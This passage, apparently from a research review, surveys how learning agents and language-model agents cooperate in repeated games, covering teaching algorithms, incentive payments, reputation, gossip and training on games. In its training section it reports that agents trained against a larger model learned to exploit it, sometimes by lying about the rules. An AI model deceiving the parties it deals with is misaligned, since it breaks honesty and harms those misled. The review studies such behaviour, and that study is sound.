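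Some committed defectors can help here, although they destroy cooperation based on contagion. When many of the players without a partner are defectors, leaving a good partner is risky. But if there are too many defectors, it is unwise to trust anyone at the start. Leaving can also help agents that learn, as it did for Russell and colleagues' learners, which left partners after a defection. Those learners, however, had no information about a partner before meeting it. Whether learners would use reputations to choose partners, and whether they would then no longer need fixed reciprocators, remains to be tested.

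Labels and refusals stop deterring defection if an agent can discard a bad reputation by taking a new name. An established player can then never be worse off than a newcomer, because it can become one. If everyone treats newcomers as good, a defector saves *c*, changes its name and is treated as good again.

Communities can respond by treating newcomers worse. In the solution that Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied in 2001, as Wolitzky describes it, newcomers always cooperate, while established players sometimes defect against them. If newcomer status lasts for one round and established players withhold cooperation with probability *d*, a player who changes names loses an expected *db*. This deters players from defecting and then changing names if *d* is greater than *c*/*b*, which is one-fifth when the benefit *b* is 5 and the cost *c* is 1.

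Established players defect against honest newcomers just as they do against defectors who return under new names, so the method loses a lot of cooperation in a population that replaces its members often. Friedman and Resnick also showed that if players sometimes make mistakes and can easily change names, average payoffs stay below a fixed limit, however patient the players are. The method also requires records that don't penalize established players for defecting against newcomers, which image scoring cannot provide.

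## Can one learner teach the others to cooperate?

Fixed reciprocators helped Anastassacos and colleagues' learners cooperate by making a good reputation worth having. The other remedy Crandall and Goodrich suggested for M-Qubed was a teacher, which also makes cooperation worthwhile for its partner. But most of the teachers researchers have built deal with one partner at a time.

### Bully and Godfather

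*Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2001) took its problem from auctions of radio licences, where bidders are not allowed to discuss a deal but can threaten each other through their bids. The paper proposed two strategies for leading a follower, which is a learner that seeks a best response.

Bully computes how a follower would respond to each of its actions, then always plays the action that gives it the highest payoff once the follower has responded. In Chicken it always goes straight, because a follower will learn to swerve. In the prisoner's dilemma it always defects.

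Godfather chooses a target, a pair of actions that gives both players more than their minimax values, and starts by playing its half. If the partner plays the other half, Godfather plays its own half again in the next round. If not, Godfather plays a strategy that holds the partner to its minimax value. In the prisoner's dilemma this is tit-for-tat.

Littman and Stone paired each teacher with two Q-learners, one with no memory and one that remembered its own last action. The prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In their version of Chicken, a player gets 3.5 for going straight alone, 3 if both swerve, 1.5 for swerving alone and 1 in a crash. The table gives each player's average payoff over the last 5,000 of 30,000 rounds.

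| Player | Prisoner's dilemma, partner without memory | Prisoner's dilemma, partner with memory | Chicken, partner without memory | Chicken, partner with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner of the same kind | 1.18 | 1.20 | 2.45 | 2.87 |
| Bully | 1.20 | 1.20 | 3.38 | 3.37 |
| Godfather | 1.38 | 2.95 | 2.85 | 2.95 |

Godfather can teach cooperation only to a learner that can connect its own actions with their consequences. The Q-learner with memory can predict Godfather's next move from its own last move, so it learns to cooperate, as Sandholm and Crites' Q-learners did with tit-for-tat. To a Q-learner without memory, Godfather's changes of behaviour look random, and defecting seems better.

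A teacher can also tie the two players' payoffs together, as zero-determinant strategies do. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (Dimou and McAvoy, 2025) derives the exact conditions under which one player can force a chosen relationship between the payoffs. For example, if a teacher can force them to be equal, a selfish partner can raise its own payoff only by raising the teacher's.

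Two teachers can do badly together because each is designed for an opponent that adapts. When two Bullies play Chicken, they crash in every round and get 1 each, less than the 1.5 either could guarantee by swerving. Two Godfathers cooperate in Chicken, but they can deadlock in games with several possible targets.

Suppose two Godfathers play the Coordination Game, where the players prefer different matches, and each aims for its own favourite. Both get 0 in the first round, and each then punishes the other for refusing its offer. From then on, neither can expect more than its minimax value of 1/3 in any round, because the other is always either playing for a different target or punishing. A follower facing a Godfather would accept its target and get 0.5.

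### How SPaM keeps account of guilt

Littman and Stone concluded that an agent facing an unknown partner should probably mix both roles. Crandall and Goodrich designed SPaM to do this in *Learning to Teach and Follow in Repeated Games* (2005). SPaM aims for the outcome, or cycle of outcomes, that maximizes the product of the players' gains over their minimax values. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4, while taking turns exploiting each other gives 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so SPaM aims for mutual cooperation.

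SPaM tracks each player's guilt, including its own. A player that departs from the target while its partner is innocent becomes guilty by the amount it gained, plus a small amount ε. In each later round, its guilt changes by its payoff minus its target payoff, so payoffs below the target reduce it. A player that departs from the target to punish a guilty partner stays innocent.

The table follows a partner that defects once, gaining 5 instead of 3, and then returns to cooperation.

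| Round | Partner | SPaM | Partner's payoff | SPaM's payoff | Partner's guilt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 | 5 − 3 + ε = 2 + ε |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 | 2 + ε + 0 − 3, below zero, so cleared |
| 3 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 | None |

The partner gets 5 over the first two rounds instead of 6, so it loses by defecting. If it defected again in the second round, it would get 1 and its guilt would fall to ε. Under the rules, a player can't fully clear its guilt while it is still defecting, so SPaM would keep punishing until the partner cooperated. The partner would then have earned 5 + 1 + 0 = 6 over three rounds instead of 9.

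SPaM chooses its moves by estimating how well each action teaches the partner and what payoff it brings. Only the target action teaches while the partner is innocent. When the partner is guilty, an action teaches if SPaM expects it to reduce the partner's payoff by at least the smaller of two amounts, the partner's guilt or the difference between the partner's target payoff and its minimax value. In the second round, this threshold is 3 − 1 = 2. Defecting meets it because it leaves the partner with at most 1, but cooperating does not because it would leave the partner with at least 3.

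SPaM usually takes the teaching action that gives it the highest payoff, so in games with more actions it can choose the adequate punishment that least reduces its own payoff. *Stackelberg punishment and bully-proofing autonomous vehicles* also looks for the behaviour that punishes a partner sufficiently with the least loss to the punisher.

Excusing the punisher also keeps one accidental defection from leading to repeated retaliation. Two tit-for-tat players take turns retaliating after such a mistake, but two SPaM agents agree on who was at fault, so the guilty one accepts a round of punishment and both return to cooperation. The norms called simple standing and stern judging similarly excuse punishment among strangers.

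### What SPaM achieved in two-player tests

Crandall and Goodrich tested an earlier version of SPaM in 2004. Two agents crossed a grid divided by a wall with four gates, and an agent defected by trying to take the shortest route, through the first gate. Each agent scored 24 if both cooperated and 15 if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 30 and its partner scored 8. Crandall and Goodrich treated a pair as settled once its choices had been the same in 17 of 20 rounds.

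| Pair | Average rounds until settled | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Two SPaM agents | 84 | Mutual cooperation |
| SPaM and fictitious play | 731 | Mutual cooperation |
| SPaM and fictitious play that also counts the next round's payoff | 965 | Mutual cooperation |
| Two fictitious-play learners | 261 | Mutual defection |
| Two fictitious-play learners that also count the next round's payoff | 170 | Mutual defection |

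SPaM taught ordinary fictitious play to cooperate, although fictitious play defected against tit-for-tat. This is probably because the agents could see each other approach the gates, so SPaM could respond to its partner's approach before the round ended. That response could affect the current round's payoff, which was the only payoff fictitious play considered. Tit-for-tat didn't punish defection until the next round.

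People also found SPaM easier to deal with. In informal tests, they reached mutual cooperation with it after an average of 84 rounds. Some also taught fictitious play to cooperate, but others gave up after two or three hundred rounds.

SPaM did less well with tit-for-tat, which is also a teacher. SPaM averaged about 21.2 per round, slightly less than the 22.5 of the fictitious-play learner that also counted the next round's payoff. SPaM and tit-for-tat sometimes took turns defecting or both defected. Crandall and Goodrich attributed this to SPaM's exploration and to its assumption that a partner shows its intentions by the gate it approaches, which tit-for-tat largely ignored.

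In 2005 they tested the version of SPaM with the guilt account in three games. In 5% of cases, an agent did the opposite of what it intended. SPaM averaged nearly 3 in the prisoner's dilemma and nearly 4 in a game of Chicken where each player scored 4 if both swerved. It reached these averages when paired with a copy of itself, with a form of fictitious play and with WoLF-PHC, a learner that adjusts its strategy gradually. Because of the errors, even two players that always intended to cooperate would average only about 2.95 in the prisoner's dilemma.

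In a third game, SPaM often needed to punish its partners for two rounds, but they remembered only the last round. SPaM still did better than the two other algorithms, though it could have earned higher payoffs with partners that remembered more.

All these tests had two players, and the 2005 version needs the full payoff table to calculate its target and measure guilt. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) studies agents that see each other's actions but not each other's rewards. Each agent uses its own rewards to estimate how the others are doing and keeps a ledger of their standing. These estimates are as useful as the true rewards in some conditions but not in others. Such a ledger could be misleading if the agents value the same things differently.

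SPaM also has no way to deal with a partner that enforces a different target. Crandall and Goodrich listed this among the weaknesses of an extended version of Godfather and acknowledged that SPaM did not fix it.

### Choosing between teachers and followers

*Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014) describes S++, an algorithm that learns which target to pursue. It has a set of ready-made strategies called experts. Some are teachers that enforce different targets, a few fair and others favouring S++. Others are followers that go along with a target the partner may be enforcing. The set also includes a best response to the partner's past behaviour and the minimax strategy.

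S++ calculates each expert's potential, which for a teacher is what it would earn if the partner learned the lesson. It also has an aspiration, which starts at the highest potential of any expert. After following an expert for *m* rounds, S++ sets

new aspiration = 0.99ᵐ × old aspiration + (1 − 0.99ᵐ) × average payoff in those rounds.

It chooses only among experts whose potential is at least as high as its aspiration, using the S-algorithm's rule of repeating a choice that has produced a high enough payoff. It also has the same safeguard against large losses as the 2011 version of M-Qubed.

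Suppose two copies play the prisoner's dilemma, and each starts with a teacher whose target is to defect every second round while its partner always cooperates. The teacher would average 4 per round and its partner 1.5, which is still above the minimax value. If each gets 1 per round during the dispute, their aspirations fall from 4 to 3 after about 40 rounds, and both can then consider mutual cooperation. The two Godfathers stay deadlocked forever because neither lowers its target.

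In *Learning in Repeated Games*, Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014) observed this pattern in Chicken. Two copies of S++ first tried to bully each other, then learned that neither would give in and settled on mutual swerving. This sometimes took more than 50 rounds, about as long as the games people played in the same study. Against a real Bully, S++ learns to give in, so play settles on the more stubborn player's target.

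Crandall tested S++ in ten two-player games with twelve kinds of partner. He measured disappointment, the difference between what S++ earned and what its best expert would have earned if S++ had used it from the start. After 1,000 rounds, average disappointment was below 0.05, with payoffs between 0 and 1. Earlier algorithms that chose among the same experts did worse, and he suggested they switched experts too often for a partner to make sense of their behaviour.

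*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 algorithms across the two-player games with two actions each, grouped into 144 types and played for 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds. S++ came first or second on all six measures at every length. M-Qubed needed very long games to do well, ranking 14th, 20th and 4th for average payoff as the games got longer. Bully shared first place for average payoff in the longest games but ranked 20th in its worst case, probably because some partners do not give in.

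### Adding cheap talk

In the first of the 2018 study's experiments, S++ and a person cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds, and pairs of people did not cooperate consistently either. Crandall and colleagues therefore created S# by adding cheap talk to S++. Cheap talk consists of non-binding messages that do not directly affect payoffs.

Before each round, both players choose messages from a fixed list. S# bases its messages on the expert it is using. A teacher might propose that both cooperate, threaten to punish a refusal, praise a partner that complies, or say that it has forgiven one that did not comply. If its partner proposes a plan, S# looks for experts that fit the plan and still meet its aspiration. It gives less weight to a partner's proposals if the partner breaks them, and it stops sending messages to a partner that keeps ignoring its proposals.

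Teachers in conflict can settle sooner if they can talk, because they no longer have to infer each other's targets from punishments. In the final study, 66 people played three games with each other and with S#. Talking doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Two S# agents cooperated even more often, and without messages they still cooperated about as often as people who could talk. People sometimes broke their promises or defected after cooperation had begun, while S# rarely did either. People who defected at that stage nearly always lost by it.

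Self-play therefore still gave the best results, but by a smaller margin than for M-Qubed. All the games had two players, and Crandall and colleagues left games with more players to future work.

### What changes with a class of pupils

In the public goods game, a teacher that withholds its unit lowers every other player's payoff by the same amount, whether or not that player defected. Suppose the teacher tracked guilt as SPaM does, in a group of ten with *r* = 1.6. A lone defector would start with guilt of about 0.84, and the teacher could lower the defector's payoff by only 0.16 per round. If the defector went back to contributing, its guilt would take six rounds to reach zero, and each of the eight innocent players would also lose 0.16 in each of those rounds. If the defector kept defecting, its guilt would grow, because it would still earn 0.68 more than its target payoff each round.

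The bystanders may also learn the wrong lesson from the punishment. A follower that contributed throughout still has its payoff fall from 1.60 to 1.44, and it cannot tell from its payoffs alone which player the teacher was targeting.

Nine teachers acting together could clear a defector's guilt in one round, since a defector that went back to contributing while the teachers withheld would get only 0.16. But the teachers would have to agree on the target, on who defected and on when to stop. Under SPaM's rule of maximising the product of gains, the only target here is for all ten learners to contribute. If some teachers were content with seven contributors, they would also have to agree on which three learners could free-ride, out of 120 possible sets.

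A designer outside the group could choose the target for everyone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls this top-down incentivisation, as opposed to bottom-up methods, where agents give each other incentives directly. It describes many results on both approaches as still largely theoretical.

### Learners that pay one another

Payments can reach one player in a group without affecting the others. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced LIO, a method in which each agent learns both how to act and how much to reward each of the other agents for what they do. The recipients add these payments to their ordinary rewards and update their strategies. The giver then plays again, sees whether the change has raised its own reward from the game, and adjusts its payments. Like LOLA, LIO takes account of how other agents learn, but a LIO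 agent shapes their learning through payments instead of through its moves in the game.

In their Escape Room game, an agent gains 10 points for leaving through a door and loses 1 for pulling a lever. The door opens only while enough other agents pull the lever. Ordinary learners never achieved a positive total. LIO agents came close to the best possible total, which is 9 with two players and 8 with three players, two of whom had to pull the lever. Yang and colleagues also report good results with five players, three of them at the lever. Each giver's computation grows only linearly with the number of agents.

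Learners that could give rewards as an ordinary action succeeded only some of the time. A reward changes the recipient's behaviour after the recipient has learned from several games, so for a giver that considers only the current game, giving lowers its own return and brings no benefit. In Yang and colleagues' two-player test of Cleanup, one LIO agent learned to clean a river while the other collected apples and rewarded the cleaner.

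Payments don't guarantee a fair division. In the two-player Escape Room, the agent at the lever could receive at most 2 in payments, so it gained at most 1 overall, while its partner got 10 from the game. The giver's payments counted as a cost when it learned how much to pay, but not when it learned how to play. Two agents that had to give up what they paid might settle on different amounts.

An agent that can reward others for their actions also has an advantage over one that cannot. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, two LIO agents cooperated and got −1 each. When Yang and colleagues paired LIO with an ordinary learner, which could not offer rewards, LIO rewarded its partner for cooperating and defected itself. Against a defector, the partner gets 1 less by cooperating than by defecting, so a reward just above 1 is enough to make cooperating the better choice. The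 partner then ends up barely better off than under mutual defection, while LIO's payoff from the game rises from −2 to 0.

A larger group adds a problem that most of these tests don't include. With two or three players in the Escape Room, only one agent leaves through the door, so it is clear who benefits and should reward whoever pulls the lever. With five players and three at the lever, two agents benefit, and each would rather the other gave the rewards.

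*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) found that LIO also stops working well when the payoffs are rescaled, even though the dilemma stays the same. In the paper's own method, DRIVE, an agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one, and both agents adjust the rewards they learn from by that difference.

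In the same prisoner's dilemma, suppose a player has been exploited for some time, so that its average is −3, while the defector reports 0. The difference is −3, so the defector learns from a reward of −3 and the exploited player from a reward of 0, as if they had swapped payoffs. With this adjustment, cooperating gives a reward 2 higher than defecting, whatever the partner does. When the defector has more neighbours, the most exploited one sets its penalty, even if the others are doing well.

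With DRIVE, an agent loses almost nothing by punishing another, but every agent has to report its rewards honestly and learn from the adjusted ones. A selfish agent would do better to stay out of the exchange and keep the reward of 0. The method therefore depends on the others using the same algorithm, much as M-Qubed's cooperation did. Altmann and colleagues prove that DRIVE rewards cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but not that agents will always learn to cooperate. They also report that it maintained cooperation in more complex games when the rewards changed.

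### Teaching in a small society

Crandall's group has since moved to games where players can help or harm particular members of a society. Skaggs, Richards and colleagues introduced the Junior High Game in *Fostering Collective Action in Complex Societies Using Community-Based Agents* (2024). Players in this game try to become popular. In each round, a player decides how many tokens to keep, how many to give to others and how many to use to attack others. A popular player's tokens have more effect.

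With the paper's settings, everyone's popularity grows by 6% per round if equally popular players give all their tokens to one another. A player that keeps everything and receives nothing loses 1%, and one that gives everything and receives nothing loses 20%. A player that uses all its tokens to attack an undefended player gains 12%, so cooperation needs some protection.

Skaggs and colleagues' agents, called CABs, work out from past exchanges which players belong together. Each agent then chooses a preferred group and decides how much to keep for defence, whether to attack anyone and which members of that group to support. An evolutionary procedure set their 90 parameters over 200 generations, favouring the agents that did best individually.

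In 18 games with eight players each, of whom two, four or six were CABs, the CABs joined groups with people and became almost as popular as they were. CABs used 0.08% of their tokens to attack, compared with 8.4% for people. In one game, a person attacked a CAB's friend, and another human friend retaliated, but the CAB did not.

Skaggs and colleagues then put eight CABs in a society with two agents programmed to work together to rob the others. The table gives average popularity after 30 rounds.

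| How the CABs got their settings | Robbers present in training | CABs | Robbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved from random settings | No | 15.7 | 146.6 |
| Evolved from random settings | Yes | 71.5 | 65.3 |
| Set by hand to retaliate for friends | No training | 262.4 | 13.2 |
| Evolved from the hand-set version | No | 9.4 | 144.9 |
| Evolved from the hand-set version | Yes | 19.6 | 125.1 |

When a robber attacked one of the agents with hand-set parameters, the victim's friends retaliated. Evolution removed this retaliation, even when robbers were present in training. Skaggs and colleagues attribute this to selection on each agent's own success, which pushed agents away from attacking anyone. Retaliation protects the whole group, but an agent that leaves it to others gets the protection without the losses that come with retaliating. CABs that evolved from random settings alongside robbers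 learned to keep all their tokens instead, which protected each of them but gave up the gains from trade.

*Toward Understanding Multi-Agent Decision Making in Complex Societies* (Skaggs, 2025) concludes that agents need to be aware of communities and to reason about others' reasoning for cooperation to last. In *Revisiting the Evolution of Cooperation in Complex Societies*, Skaggs and Crandall (2026) tested the effect of information more directly by varying what agents in the Junior High Game could observe. They studied strategies that spread by evolution and reported the results as shares of a population.

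When agents could respond only to the society's overall behaviour, as in a public goods game, cooperation collapsed and the strategy of keeping all tokens took over. When they could track how each partner had treated them, reciprocators thrived and sustained cooperation, but a strategy that attacked weak players until they had little left to take also survived, at 30–40% of the population.

When agents could also see how others treated one another, cooperation became the norm, but in some societies agents still gained by occasionally exploiting weaker players. In *Modeling Human Behavior in a Strategic Network Game with Complex Group Dynamics* (2025), Skaggs and Crandall had seen similar behaviour among people. Societies dominated by such exploiters were often the most productive, so the target that prevailed could raise total output while harming the weakest members.

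## Do groups of language-model agents cooperate?

Most of the learners described so far needed thousands of rounds to find a good strategy, but a language model can start from a written description of the rules. Groups of identical models often cooperate, but one player running on a different model can make the group fail. Language models also cooperate less when their partners keep changing, unless they have a good way to tell one another how those partners behaved.

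### Three kinds of learning

A language model can adapt during a game without changing its weights, the numbers set in training. Its prompt before each move includes the history of play, so the model can respond to what its partners have done. This adaptation lasts only as long as the history stays in the prompt.

A population can also change through inheritance, again without any change to a model's weights. New agents receive strategies or advice from earlier agents that did well, or users copy the model and instructions of a more successful user.

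Researchers can also train a model further on games, adjusting its weights to make higher-earning moves more likely. This is closest to how a Q-learner learns. Weis and colleagues trained small sequence models this way, and the models also adapted during play.

### Sharing a limited resource

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, a simulation where agents harvest from a shared resource that regrows unless they take too much. Each group consisted of five copies of one model, which adapted only through their prompts. Most models exhausted the resource, and even the best had a survival rate below 54%. Communication between the agents was critical to sustaining the resource.

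Poor foresight may explain some of these failures. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt that addresses this by telling each agent that the resource will shrink if everyone takes more than a stated amount.

*Theory of Scene* (2026) increased the GovSim population from 5 to 100. Under every standard method, cooperation had nearly collapsed once there were 50 agents. But the resource stayed the same size, so the sustainable harvest fell from 10 units per agent in a group of 5 to 1 unit in a group of 50. At 100 agents it was half a unit, and since agents could take only whole units, half of them had to take nothing for the harvest to be sustainable. The paper's own method divides the sustainable harvest by the number of agents. Hardly any agents using it took too much in the first round, which suggests that many agents using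 the standard methods had failed to work out their share.

Results from one group size may not carry over to another, even when agents face no social dilemma. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that the effect of group size in a simple coordination game was non-linear and depended on the model.

### One different player in a group of six

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of identical agents with mixed groups. Six players started with 40 units each and contributed 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group contributed at least 120 units in total, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they all lost everything with probability *p*.

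If each player contributes an equal share of 2 units per round, the group reaches the target of 120 exactly and each player keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average, so reaching the target is better for the group only when *p* is above one half. The table shows how six copies of each model did over 110 games, with *p* ranging from 0 to 1.

| Model | Games that reached the target | Average contribution per player when *p* = 0 |
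|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 20.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 18.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 37.4 |

All the models except Grok contributed roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk, which only cost them money. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, groups of people reached the target in half of their games when *p* was 0.9 and in none when it was 0.1. The copies' success therefore seems to come largely from a tendency to contribute equal shares.

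The models responded more to their partners than to the risk. When Huynh and colleagues placed one model with five scripted partners, the partners' behaviour explained 69% to 92% of the variation in what four of the models contributed, while risk explained at most 5%. But Qwen and Grok kept contributing heavily after the group had reached its target or could no longer reach it. The prompt did not display the running total, so poor arithmetic may explain some of this.

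Groups of six Gemini copies always reached the target, but groups of five copies and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, leaving the group at 118. Qwen keeps 2 extra units this way, but if *p* is 0.9, its expected payoff falls from 20 to 2.2. Its partners' expected payoffs fall to 2, so Qwen ends up only 0.2 units ahead of them.

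Groups of Claude or Grok could still succeed with the same partner because they contributed more than they needed to. A single Grok player also enabled five Qwen players to succeed in most games. Players that contributed more than necessary were therefore more robust to an unlike partner than players that contributed exactly what was needed. These results come from one prompt and a few inexpensive models, with ten games for each mixture of models at each level of risk.

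### Changing partners and reputation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of six models in three two-player dilemmas and a three-player public goods game. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each model was instructed to maximise its own points. In the repeated games, there was always an 80% chance of another round, and players could see the last three rounds.

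In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after models that earned more had spread through a simulated population.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| A single round | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated rounds with the same partners | 59% | 99% |
| New partners each round, with their past actions visible | 32% | not tested |
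| The same, with the records of their earlier partners too | 23% | not tested |
| A mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

A mediator plays on behalf of the agents who delegate to it, and its choice can depend on how many do. For example, it can cooperate if everyone delegates and defect otherwise. A contract requires agents to pay one another depending on what they do. The agents proposed and voted on the terms of both mediators and contracts, and the group often needed only one good proposal.

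Selection raised cooperation partly by removing the models that handled these arrangements badly, so the high figures in the last column come from less varied populations.

Reputation did poorly, although it could have worked in theory. In Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, so an 80% chance of another round is enough to make a good record worth having if partners respond to it. The models punished defection, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Adding the records of earlier partners, which should help players tell whether a defection was punishment or exploitation, made the results slightly worse.

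Some older models cooperate even with strangers. Gao and Raffo (2026) tested five small open models in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*. Several cooperated more than 80% of the time when their opponents kept changing, compared with 28.5% for people. GPT-4o, the oldest model in Tewolde and colleagues' study, cooperated about half the time in most of the single-round games. Agents like these raise the average rate of cooperation, but other agents can exploit them.

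### Gossip

Language models can also describe a partner's conduct in words. In Zhu, Lin and colleagues' *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), one agent decides whether to give up something to help another, and no pair meets twice. The recipient then sends everyone a message about what happened, in one of five tones. Without these messages, six of the eight models never helped, and the highest rate of helping was 36%, for GPT-4o Mini. With them, the rates ranged from 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode.

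Zhu and colleagues then replaced the gossip messages with a single digit, 0 or 1. Cooperation fell sharply when the agents had no agreed meaning for the digits, and several models still did worse than with gossip when the meaning was agreed. Anastassacos and colleagues' Q-learners had a similar problem, since some learned to help only partners with the label meant for defectors. Words such as "selfish" already have a shared meaning, so language models that gossip don't have to establish one.

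Gossip also let the agents punish individual defectors. When one agent always defected, the others helped it less as bad reports accumulated. With most models, two defectors that praised each other and slandered everyone else still earned less than the honest agents.

Gossip may not be the only reason Zhu and colleagues found higher cooperation rates than Tewolde and colleagues did. In Zhu and colleagues' study, all the agents in each population except the added attackers ran on the same model, and the agents were told to value the future more. Neither study shows how well gossip works among different models.

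Studies disagree about how reasoning ability affects cooperation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported that reasoning models became free riders in public goods games with a punishment mechanism. Zhu and colleagues found that reasoning models cooperated when gossip made it worthwhile, but mostly stopped when the game had a known last round, as the theory of rational players predicts. Some chat models kept cooperating even when the last round was known. In Tewolde and colleagues' single-round games, newer models defected with or without reasoning, so reasoning can't be the only cause of defection.

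### Strategies passed from one generation to the next

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) let agents donate part of their resources to random partners, who received twice the amount donated. Donors saw information about the recipient's reputation. After each game, the best-performing half survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' advice. Over ten generations, donations rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and did not reliably increase among those built on Gemini 1.5.

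*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that selection may not have caused these changes. A model might write more generous strategies each time it revises someone's advice, regardless of which agents survive. A comparison group with randomly chosen survivors would separate the two explanations.

Newer models still tend to write cooperative strategies for pairs. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a prisoner's dilemma of 1,000 rounds. Each population of 12 started with four players of each type, and the types that scored higher spread until only one was left. Cooperative strategies won most often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

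When 10% of moves went wrong at random, that number fell to 7. When eight of the 12 players also started out aggressive, aggressive strategies won most often in every combination. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models, so OpenAI's low ranking in Vallinder and Hughes's results did not carry over to its newer model.

Larger groups do worse under this kind of selection. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies as computer programs, following either collective or selfish instructions. They then simulated 512 users who played 20-round games in groups of 4 or 64 and tended to copy the model and instruction type of users who earned more. Welfare in the table runs from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best.

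| Game | Collective instructions, groups of 4 | Collective instructions, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Even the 23% in the collective-risk game is no gain from cooperation, because a group of 64 in which everyone defects scores about 24%. The worst outcome in that game is to miss the target by one contributor, so universal defection scores above the minimum.

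Cooperation declines in the public goods game partly because the multiplication factor stayed at 2, so contributors lose more in larger groups. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperators, who then earn enough for others to copy them.

Group size alone did not always prevent cooperation. When every player in the shared-resource game followed collective instructions, Claude's and GPT's strategies achieved high welfare at every size up to 256, while Gemini's achieved only about 50% welfare in groups of 64. The larger groups in the table did badly mainly because selfish instructions had spread.

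A larger population can have the opposite effect if the groups stay small. Huynh and colleagues used the results of their six-player games to simulate which models would spread. In a population of six, everyone plays in the same group, where the lowest contributor always has the highest expected payoff, so Qwen did best. In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, Gemini did best at moderate and high risk, because its players often met one another and reached the target. The change occurred at a population of only seven or eight.

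### Training on games

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models from several families on three two-player dilemmas. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the models became greedy in all three dilemmas, even the models that had started out fairly cooperative. Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment, Duque and colleagues' shaping method, to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against its current self and saved earlier versions.

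In one of the games, two players divide items that they value differently, and each gets more of an item by asking for more. The table gives average payoffs per round.

| Pair | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies trained with Advantage Alignment | 109.8 | 109.8 |
| Advantage Alignment and a fixed greedy strategy | 82.0 | 86.5 |
| A fixed cooperative strategy and a fixed greedy one | 68.3 | 141.7 |
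| Two fixed greedy strategies | 82.5 | 82.5 |

The trained agents also resisted exploitation by a partner that learned. When Piche and colleagues froze them and trained new agents to earn as much as possible against them, the new agents learned to cooperate. Agents trained in the same way against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, learned to exploit it, sometimes by lying about the rules. The store of earlier versions mattered most in the game of dividing items, where agents trained without it became greedy. Meulemans and colleagues and Weis and colleagues also found that varied training partners helped.

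These tests included unfamiliar partners, but never more than one at a time. When two agents trained with Advantage Alignment played each other, both came from the same training run, so it is unknown whether separately trained agents would cooperate. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and the method failed in all three runs with a model from another family.

Segura and colleagues, in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained copies of a 2-billion-parameter model to influence what a partner learned. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaping agent averaged 3.96 per round and its partner 0.10, while two ordinary learners got 1 each. In Stag Hunt, each player got 3.96 with a shaping agent present and 1.30 without one.

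Shaping led to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only after Segura and colleagues changed the shaping agent's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome. They varied how cooperative the partners were at the start, but they trained a new shaping agent for each partner and tested it only with that partner. They therefore did not test shaping with unfamiliar partners or in groups.

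### Do the models recognise the games?

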